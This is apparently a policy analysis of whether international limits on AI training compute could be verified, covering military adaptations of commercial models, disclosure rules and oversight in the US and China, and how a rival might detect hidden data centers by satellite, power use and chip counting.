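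Claude Gov may have needed something in between. Anthropic says it has a better command of "languages and dialects critical to national security operations" and is better at interpreting cybersecurity data and understanding intelligence and defense documents. Instructions alone would not teach a model a dialect, so Anthropic probably trained on additional text. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models can operate in top secret environments, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic trained them on top secret material. Training a model of the size assumed here on even 100 billion tokens of new text would have taken about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the threshold.

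Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with its models after delivery and says it has no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI runs its own classifiers on its cloud deployment and keeps cleared staff involved, so it would be more likely to notice if the customer began training.

### Reinforcement learning on military tasks

Reinforcement learning can use far more computing than fine-tuning because the model generates its own training material, often by attempting the same task many times. Each token takes about 2 × P operations to generate and 6 × P to learn from, a total of 8 × P.

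If the Pentagon had 10,000 problems and a developer ran the 200-billion-weight model 1,000 times on each, at 20,000 tokens an attempt, the total would be 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 93 H100s for 100 days. With 100,000 problems and 100,000 tokens an attempt, which might suit an agent carrying out a long cyber operation, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4,600 H100s for the same period. Both chip counts are probably low, since chips tend to run less efficiently when generating text than when training on it.

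Commercial practice covers a similar range. DeepSeek reported using 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1, about 5 percent of what it had used to train V3. Six months after R1's release, xAI said it had used about as much computing for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. If Epoch's total for Grok 4 is right, the reinforcement learning alone took about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to exceed a limit of 10^26.

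The evidence that the military uses this method is only suggestive so far. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon could give the companies benchmark datasets (sets of test problems) for its own uses. A test that software can mark can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. But a developer could just as well use it to compare finished models, and the government blacked out the descriptions of later additions to the contracts.

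The method suits some military tasks much better than others. In a simulated network, software can check whether a break-in succeeded, so a developer can run millions of attempts overnight. An intelligence assessment may have no known right answer for years, if ever, so people would have to grade the attempts, which would limit the number to thousands. The first large programme of this kind would therefore most likely be in cyber operations, an area that would also alarm a rival.

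### A new model from scratch

A government could also have a developer train a new model that the public never sees. The contract passages and product announcements described above cover only adaptations of existing models. However, the contracts are heavily redacted, and a secret programme would be unlikely to appear in a press release.

A government may not want to pre-train its own frontier model. Pre-training takes tens of trillions of tokens, most of them from public sources, so a secret model would have much the same general knowledge as a commercial one, and the government would have to pay the full cost of training again. Training a commercial model further on secret material achieves most of the benefit with a fraction of a percent of the computing. A government might still pay for its own model if it feared hidden flaws in a supplier's model, wanted a design that no company would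 sell, or thought commercial developers were moving too slowly. An agreement that capped commercial models would add another reason, because a secret training run would then be the only way to get a stronger model.

A large agency would still have the resources for a training run at 10^26 FLOP. The run needs 40 megawatts, about 3 percent of the 1.3 gigawatts Amazon plans to add for government customers. A run to match the commercial frontier of 2026 could take nearly half of that capacity, even with Blackwell chips.

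### Why compute is an imperfect measure of capability

Limits on training compute are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable. This is broadly true of models that one developer trains with the same methods in the same year, but it becomes less reliable as methods change.

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used the falling price of running models to estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year. At the MIT rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, or 3,200 H100s for 100 days instead of 29,000. Under Epoch's range, it would need about 1,000 to 9,000 chips.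 A fixed threshold would therefore permit much stronger models after a few years, and a state with better secret algorithms could deploy one while technically complying with the agreement.

A FLOP used for reinforcement learning on break-ins may add far more to a model's hacking ability than one used for training on general web pages, but both count equally towards the limit. DeepSeek used an additional 5 percent of computing on reinforcement learning to turn a conventional chatbot into one of the strongest mathematical reasoners of early 2025. The same share of a 10^26 FLOP run would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

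More computing at inference can also improve a model's results without further training. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles. It scored 76 percent at one setting and 88 percent with 172 times as much computing per puzzle. An agency with a large classified data center could give an important question a thousand attempts where a commercial customer would pay for one, and a training total would not include that computing.

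Distillation transfers ability from a strong model to a weaker one by training the weaker model on the strong one's answers. DeepSeek did this with 800,000 samples, most of them from R1. A distilled model with 32 billion weights solved 73 percent of the problems on a demanding American mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent for the same base model after DeepSeek trained it directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model saw each one twice, the distillation took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A government with a frontier model on its network could use that model's answers in the same way, though its contract might forbid this. The weaker model's training total would then leave out most of the computing that produced its ability.

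Compute is still a useful measure despite these problems, because someone had to train the strong model that distillation copies, and the strongest models each year have mostly come from developers with very large clusters. Compute is best treated as a rough limit on what a state could build with known methods, and estimates of how much compute a given capability requires have to come down as those methods improve.

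### Which adaptations could cross a threshold

The table compares the illustrative figures with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It counts only the training added by the adaptation.

| Form of adaptation | Public evidence | Added training (FLOP) | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a finished model | Documented: o3 on Venado | None | None |
| New instructions or filters | Likely on GenAI.mil | None | None |
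| Fewer refusals | Documented for Claude Gov, method unpublished | 6 × 10^19 | Under a millionth |
| Fine-tuning on secret documents | Reported plan | 1.2 × 10^22 | About 0.01% |
| Reinforcement learning on military tasks | Possible | 3 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^25, or more | 0.3% to 16%, or more |
| New model from scratch | Possible | 10^26 or more | 100% or more |

Only the last two could matter to a limit on training compute. An agency could fine-tune a thousand models, each on its own archive of 20 million pages, and together they would use only about an eighth of the threshold. An agreement could exempt such work with little risk, which helps because a few hundred chips are easy to hide. Large-scale reinforcement learning is harder to classify, since it begins as an adaptation of an existing model but can grow into a run as large as the original training run.

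Whether a government model crosses a compute limit depends on how the agreement counts training added to a commercial model. California's law adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. Under that rule, a commercial model that had already used 9 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the 10^26 line after another 10^25 of secret training, which 2,900 H100s could do in 100 days. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A state could stay below a third indefinitely by modifying the model in stages, unless the stages were counted together. California's cumulative rule suits an arms limit better, but it requires both sides to know how much compute the commercial model had already used.

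A limit on capability would give almost the opposite ranking. Training a model to refuse less takes almost no computing, but it can give users access to dangerous knowledge already in the weights. If inspectors saw the public version of a model refuse to help with a cyberattack, they would learn little about what the government's version would do.

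## What is disclosed about these models today?

To tell whether a government model has crossed a compute limit, a rival would need to know how much computing went into the commercial model and how much the government or its suppliers added. American developers seldom publish the first figure, and there seems to be no public record of the second. The public knows much more about which companies supply the models and what the military may do with them, mostly from a lawsuit and the companies' own statements.

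### Contracts and published terms

In September 2026, The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract documents that it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents, many of them heavily redacted, cover the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four developers and later amendments.

The legible parts of the agreements show that the companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and to forecast the risks of their next models so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise". The Pentagon could brief them in turn on its operations and plans. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, also lets company engineers work inside military commands. A Chinese analyst could conclude from this that the Pentagon learns about new frontier models early, but could not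 find out what the companies tell it.

The Intercept reports no clause that caps training or requires anyone to disclose how much takes place, though one could be redacted. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the absence may mean little.

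OpenAI has published extracts from its agreement with the Pentagon. They permit "all lawful purposes", but the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. On 2 March 2026, after public criticism, the company added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans. It also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. These terms cover who uses the model, for what, and where it runs, but they don't limit how large a model OpenAI and the Pentagon could train.

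OpenAI also says its classifiers let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. In this form of verification, the company is checking its own customer, and in the published text it does not promise to report what it finds.

Less is public about the other suppliers. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites an unnamed source as saying that one company's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The article does not identify the company. Spending records disclose even less. Harris and Cho found one contract with Anthropic, a State Department award of $18,960, on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database. Anthropic's far larger Pentagon agreement does not appear there, possibly because it was a prototype deal signed outside the ordinary procurement rules.

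Members of Congress say they have been told little more. In a letter to Hegseth of 6 July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, complained that the department had given no details of the eight May agreements beyond the standard of "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of each, whether the terms were identical, and why the department had chosen Reflection, which had yet to release a model publicly. Her other questions deal mainly with autonomous weapons, surveillance and the testing of models for accuracy. She does not ask how much training the department does or plans to do, so even complete answers would not give a rival the figure it needs. The letter is also one opponent's account, and it can't show what the department told cleared committee staff in private.

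The closest thing to a duty to disclose how these models are trained comes from President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke" AI, which required the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued contract language to enforce the order. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may ask vendors about model training and evaluations, depending on the system's use and risk. Vendors give their answers to the department, not the public. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* adds that the White House budget memo behind the Pentagon's guidance does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

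### Safety frameworks and system cards

When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, a report that describes the tests they ran and the results. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that its Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". The announcement includes no results, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a system card for Claude Gov, although its cards for public models can be more than a hundred pages long.

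The claim may well be true, but the same tests can give different results on a different model. Anthropic changed how readily Claude Gov refuses requests, which is one of the things safety tests measure. Such changes can also have side effects. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model even on harmless material could make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Readers therefore cannot assume that the test results in the public model's card hold for the government version.

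The larger developers also publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These list the capabilities a company considers dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards it will apply once a model has them. They focus mainly on what a model can do, whoever buys it, so they could in principle cover a government-only version. But neither framework appears to commit the company to publishing a separate report on such a version.

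These frameworks are also a poor fit for military customers. They treat skill at breaking into computer networks as a danger to keep away from most users, but a military may be buying the model for that skill. A company could follow its framework faithfully by restricting the skill to vetted government staff, which would worry a rival more than reassure it.

If developers published full cards for their government versions, a limit on capability would become easier to check. The cards would help much less with checking a limit on scale, because they rarely state how much compute went into training.

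### What the law leaves out

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that their suppliers sell, or their owners use, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A commercial model therefore remains subject to the Act even if it also runs on a classified network, but a version built only for a defence ministry is exempt. A version made only for the American government would usually fall outside the Act even without this exclusion, because nobody offers it on the European market.

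The Act, however, gives European officials access to one of the two figures a rival would want. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission if the model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. It must also document the compute used and provide that record to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission may therefore be able to learn that a commercial model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, as in the earlier example of a model close to the threshold. The Commission must keep this information confidential, so neither the public nor Beijing learns it, and it has no right to know what the Pentagon added.

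The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the United States signed under President Biden, has a broader exclusion. Under Article 3, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the convention. A state also "shall not be required to apply" it to other national security activities, on the understanding that these still respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions.

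California's frontier AI law has no blanket exclusion for the military. It requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and its definition of deployment covers making the model available to any third party, which, as written, could include the Pentagon. But the developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect "the national security of the United States", and the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. The Pentagon could therefore remove the duty to publish by putting a secrecy clause in its contract. The report need not state training compute, although filing one implies that the model's training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

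New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. These laws bind developers. No state could use a frontier AI law to make the Pentagon itself publish anything, because the US Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government directly.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and very large computing clusters to the Commerce Department. The reports were confidential, but the requirement shows that a government can ask developers how much compute they used to train a model without asking what the model is for. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

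### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in military and intelligence work. A companion framework banned certain uses, identified "high-impact" ones that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to the privacy group EPIC's article *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The framework also required agencies to send the president's national security adviser a yearly list of their high-impact uses.

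None of this remains in force as presidential policy. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", including the inventory requirement. Individual agencies may still keep lists under their own rules. The new memorandum ordered a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, or by early September. That policy must include "reporting requirements" and should follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules require public inventories of AI uses, but they exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date, so outsiders may never see all the rules that apply.

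Opinions differ on whether this is a retreat. EPIC objects that the new text has no equivalent of the 2024 framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) argues that the old memorandum slowed adoption and left the military dependent on single vendors. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets the new memorandum and a 2 June executive order on AI security, taken together, as signs that the government is more cautious than it was in 2025. Klare's reading and EPIC's are compatible, because the executive order sets up testing of commercial models, while the memorandum loosens the rules on what the government does with its own models.

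The loss of the inventory matters less for a limit on scale than it might seem, because the inventory recorded uses. An entry might have described a tool for choosing surveillance targets, but not how much compute trained it. Two other passages in the new memorandum are more relevant to scale. One allows agencies to customise commercial models internally, or to develop their own where a commercial product won't do. The other calls for a plan to commission high-security AI computing facilities. A rival can read both on the White House website and learn that agencies may train secret models and that more secret computing is on the way, but it won't find figures for either there.

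The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a model the military depends on. This protects commanders if a supplier changes its mind during a war. It also means a developer who discovered a breach of an international limit could not enforce the limit by withdrawing its model.

### Oversight in secret

Some members of Congress can review classified programmes. American law requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The armed services and appropriations committees receive annual reports on special access programmes, which are the Pentagon's most tightly guarded projects. For the most sensitive of these, the defense secretary may omit details from the reports and share them only with the senior members of each committee. A secret training run that cost hundreds of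 millions of dollars would need funding, so some legislators would probably have the right to ask about it.

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, can read classified records too. The Pentagon's inspector general has less freedom than most because the defense secretary can stop an audit to protect national security, although Congress must then be told. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

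Such oversight depends on how actively the overseers pursue it. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that lawmakers were using a defense policy bill to weaken the rules on contractors' cost data and on testing whether products work. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which may lead to closer oversight. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* cites a former congressional investigator who expects inquiries into no-bid contracts and AI policy.

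The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models with their developers' consent. The 2024 White House memorandum said that the responsibilities of CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, "do not extend" to systems that the government was considering for national security use. The agencies that wanted a system were to evaluate it themselves. The memorandum also called for the NSA to build a classified programme to test how far models could help with cyberattacks, and for the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks, with yearly reports to the president.

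The 2026 memorandum removed that formal exclusion but did not give the job to CAISI. Under it, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the director of national intelligence are to write the test methods "at appropriate classification levels". Testing of commercial models under the June executive order is voluntary, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as run by the NSA. The NSA, itself part of the military, would therefore be vouching for models that other parts of the military use.

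The UK's AI Security Institute publishes more. In December 2025 it reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, as Harris and Cho note. A foreign government can learn a good deal from the institute's published results about the commercial model a government version is based on, but the institute does not appear to have published a test of any government-only version.

Even when this oversight works well, it gives a rival little evidence. A senator who learns the size of a secret training run would commit a crime by telling Beijing, and any public assurance would come from an official of the state under suspicion. Silence is no more informative, since the overseers could have found nothing, never asked, or approved of what they found. American overseers also check whether a programme is lawful, effective and worth the money. A training run that broke an international limit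 might pass all three tests, especially if Congress had never written the limit into law.

Overseers make a large secret harder to keep, because more people know about it and some may object, but exposure can take years. The NSA began its PRISM surveillance programme in 2007 with the knowledge of the intelligence committees, and the public learned of it in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. Disclosure after six years is of little use to a rival when a breakout may take only weeks.

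### What China discloses

China's rules have a similar gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and the internet regulator publishes lists of registered services. The measures do not cover organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so a model on a military network falls outside them.

The Chinese government publishes an annual defence budget with very little detail and no figure for the PLA's spending on AI computing. Its position paper on military AI, submitted to the United Nations in 2021, urges states to be prudent and to keep weapons under human control, but does not describe any Chinese system. The only other source is the PLA's open tenders, which presumably omit its secret purchases.

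China also has no counterpart to The Intercept's lawsuit or Warren's letter. Its regulations on open government information entitle citizens to request some records, but state secrets are exempt and no independent court is likely to order the PLA to release a contract. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, supervises its own auditors. American analysts therefore don't even have a public record of which questions Chinese legislators asked without getting an answer.

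Chinese developers often disclose more about their models than their American competitors do. DeepSeek has published its models' weights and the chip-hours used in training, and in 2025 CAISI tested several of the models and published the findings. If a PLA institute runs an unmodified copy, American officials can examine the same model themselves, whereas Chinese analysts have no such access to the weights of Claude or ChatGPT. But once either military trains its version further, the public model becomes a poor guide to the secret one, and neither government publishes anything that would show how much the two differ.

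## What can a rival see from outside?

A rival that gets no figures from the other government can still usually find a large data center and estimate how many chips it holds, but it can rarely tell what those chips are doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, describes ten ways of checking a limit on AI. Five of them, which the survey groups as national technical means, need no permission from the state under suspicion: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. A rival can also learn from hacking and from scientific papers without permission.

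A state can hide a training run in a secret building, which a rival must then find, or among permitted work in a known building, where the rival must work out what is going on inside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its catalog of 28 ways to check limits on research, separating methods for finding covert projects from methods for verifying how declared chips are used. Outside evidence is much better for finding buildings than for working out what happens inside them, which is mostly what a rival needs to know about classified deployments.

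### Searching for a secret building

A rival can identify a large data center by its cooling equipment. Epoch AI keeps a public catalog of such sites. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers start with news reports and satellite imagery, then study permits and company disclosures. The images show the type of cooling, the number of units and sometimes the number of fans on each, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch uses these details to estimate the site's power supply, and uses the power supply to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* claims "surprisingly narrow margins" for the results. Permits and hardware specifications help narrow those margins, but a secret military site is unlikely to publish either.

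Small sites are much harder to pick out. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container.

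The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more analysts, so their limit may well be lower. But the 10-megawatt figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. Wasil and colleagues mention underground construction and disguised cooling as possible ways to hide a site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a state could easily hide a data center that way. The two views are compatible if "easily" means at low cost, since a government may be willing to spend more.

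Thermal imagery can show whether a site is running. SatVu, which sells such images, says one of its images of a large Texas data center shows which parts are active and which are dormant. Satellite Evolution reports that the site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Heat gives little sign of whether the machines are mining bitcoin, answering analysts' questions or training a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite imagery as "one complementary layer" for checking future agreements, which seems about right.

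A rival can also look at a site's electricity use. Wasil and colleagues note that the total energy reaching a site gives a rough estimate of how many operations its chips perform, though it is probably accurate enough to detect only large violations. The rival would need the utility's records, by agreement or by theft, and some sites don't get their power from a utility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A military could therefore power a large cluster off the grid. As *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* proposes, a meter at the site could reveal more than total energy use, but the host would have to allow it.

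### Counting chips

Analysts can also estimate the world total of advanced AI chips and subtract the ones they can trace. They can do this because few companies are able to make the chips or the equipment and memory they require. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* considers secret production of frontier chips infeasible for now.

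The paper starts from 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch's data. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Researchers could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is too high to be very reassuring.

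Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The sites in Epoch's catalog house only 15 percent of the 20.2 million, partly because Epoch looked only for large sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' statements and records could expose a site that chip ownership data misses.

Smuggling can leave large gaps in a ledger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. The estimate's 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

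Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the amount each was likely to sell. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, agree reasonably well, but the first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch puts between 10 and 80 percent.

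Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch says it is possible that none of the other 50,000 went to China. If the manufacturer cannot quickly account for a customer's chips, a foreign government will struggle to do so.

Many of the chips that smugglers hid from Washington are probably in ordinary commercial data centers. The smuggling is not evidence that the PLA has them or that Beijing has put them in secret buildings, but an American negotiator would have to allow for the chance that a Chinese declaration left some of them out.

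A Chinese analyst studying American classified computing faces a different gap. Sales records might show that Amazon bought a batch of chips, but not whether it installed them in a commercial data hall or a secret one. Leaks sometimes help. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) cites current and former officials who revealed a secret request for advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Nebraska site that also cost an estimated $9 billion and holds about 199,000 H100-equivalents. If the spy agencies got the same computing power for that sum, their chips could pass the illustrative threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. The comparison is crude because Google uses chips of its own design, but it gives Beijing a better idea of the intelligence agencies' computing than any official document described so far.

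### Which training runs are big enough to notice?

The table compares the earlier estimates of training runs with the 10-megawatt detection limit. Each run lasts 100 days and has a building to itself.

| Training run | Chips | Power | Could a satellite find the building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 H100s | 0.4 MW | No |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,600 H100s | 6 MW | Probably not |
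| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 H100s, or 11,600 Blackwell chips | 40 MW, or 23 MW | Yes, unless someone hides it well |
| Commercial frontier of 2025–26 | 58,000 to 290,000 Blackwell chips | 120 to 580 MW | Yes, and hiding it would be hard |

Whether outsiders can police a limit depends on where the negotiators set it. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which specify a level of training compute to prohibit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Few governments could hide a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would take 290,000 H100s and about 400 megawatts for 100 days, but the hardware for a run of 10^24 would fit in a large office.

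A state could train more slowly at a site too small to be noticed from outside. A site with 5,000 Blackwell chips draws 10 megawatts and would need about 230 days to perform 10^26 operations, but the delay would give spies and informants more time to notice the project.

Better algorithms will shrink these sites further. At the MIT rate given earlier, a 100-day run two years from now could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP while using 4.5 megawatts, less than half the detection limit. An agreement that relied on satellites would have to lower its threshold as methods improved, and the threshold would soon be too low to verify by satellite.

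A state might also divide a training run among several sites. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes research at Google DeepMind that made training across distant data centers 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. This weakens the assumption that a large run needs one huge building. A rival might still detect the run, since every extra site needs its own staff, power and deliveries.

### How likely is a hidden site to be caught?

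The most specific public estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario, Plan A, in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to track down all AI chips and move them to sites that both can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports that the group expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group relies on customer records and the concentration of most chips in enormous data centers.

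A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's more carefully worded estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80 percent confidence range and assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99 percent of AI computing sits in large data centers that states could declare. These figures look consistent but don't corroborate one another, because they all come from one project.

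The same comment gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the secret project, a small share of the world's chips but enough to perform 10^26 operations in under two days. Even with Blackwell chips, the project would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, nearly as much as Amazon's whole planned expansion for government customers. A reply in the thread points out that the estimate does not account for the chance that someone detects the project, which is a large omission for a project of this size.

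None of these numbers is the probability that a rival would find a particular hidden site, and nobody appears to have published a tested figure of that kind. Wasil and colleagues suggest that several imperfect methods could cover one another's weaknesses. Suppose that five methods each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden site within a year. If they fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

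1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

But an operator who disguises the cooling well will probably also vet the staff and buy the chips discreetly. Suppose instead that each method has a 50 percent chance of catching a careless operator and a 10 percent chance of catching a careful one. If half the operators are careful, each method's average chance is still 30 percent, but the combined chance of catching a careful operator falls to 41 percent. Governments with experience of running secret programmes belong in the careful group.

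### Understanding a known building

Epoch can estimate the capacity of the Omaha site fairly precisely, but it labels Google DeepMind's use of the site "speculative". The site is a commercial building that nobody is trying to conceal. If outsiders are unsure who uses it, they have little chance of learning which jobs run in a classified enclave.

Most known American classified deployments pose this second kind of problem. Amazon announced its expansion, the Army named the bases where it wants data centers, and Los Alamos published the name of its classified supercomputer. A forbidden training run could use only a few percent of Amazon's planned capacity, and the buildings would look no different from above. A government that wanted to cheat would also have good reason to prefer a known site, because an undeclared building is evidence of a violation once found, while observers already expect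 a data center that serves intelligence agencies to be busy.

China is harder to judge because little is public about the PLA's computing. American analysts may have to find the buildings before they can work out what happens in them, and smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. But Chinese planners have the same reason to hide a run inside a site with an innocent explanation.

Imagery cannot show whether thousands of chips are training one model, but a spy who hacked in and read the operator's job schedule could find out in minutes. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which found that neither AI laboratories nor data centers could stop a capable state from stealing a model's weights. Lawfare adds that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same commercial buildings, where an attacker can walk in and plant a device.

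Classified networks mostly lack these weaknesses, so Chinese hackers might learn how much computing power went into a commercial model without learning how much the Pentagon added. Stolen evidence is also awkward to use, because a government that publishes it may reveal how it broke in, and the accused state can call the documents forgeries.

Informants can explain what a building is for, which no sensor can. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding them, and cite an American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Such a scheme might work against a company that breaks its own country's rules. It offers much less to a cleared engineer at a military site, who would be reporting to a foreign power and risking a long prison sentence. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, still predicts that human sources will become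 more important. It argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and flood analysts with disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate.

Published research gives clues about methods and people, and sometimes a lack of it is also a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. A similar silence about AI would reveal less today, because the leading American AI companies already say little about how they train their models.

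### Arnold's case against relying on observation

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) is the fullest critique of MAIM's dependence on such evidence. Arnold distinguishes two damaging errors. In a false alarm, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China is racing ahead, and sabotage what is really a national cloud computing project. In a missed breakthrough, American spies could overlook a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first.

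Even a good detector would produce many false alarms, because most data centers aren't breaking any limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Suppose one of them is breaking a limit, and analysts catch a real violation 90 percent of the time but wrongly suspect 2 percent of compliant sites. They would suspect about ten compliant sites, and each suspicion would have only an 8 percent chance of being right. That might justify a diplomatic inquiry, but hardly a military strike. Analysts would probably suspect classified sites more often than others.

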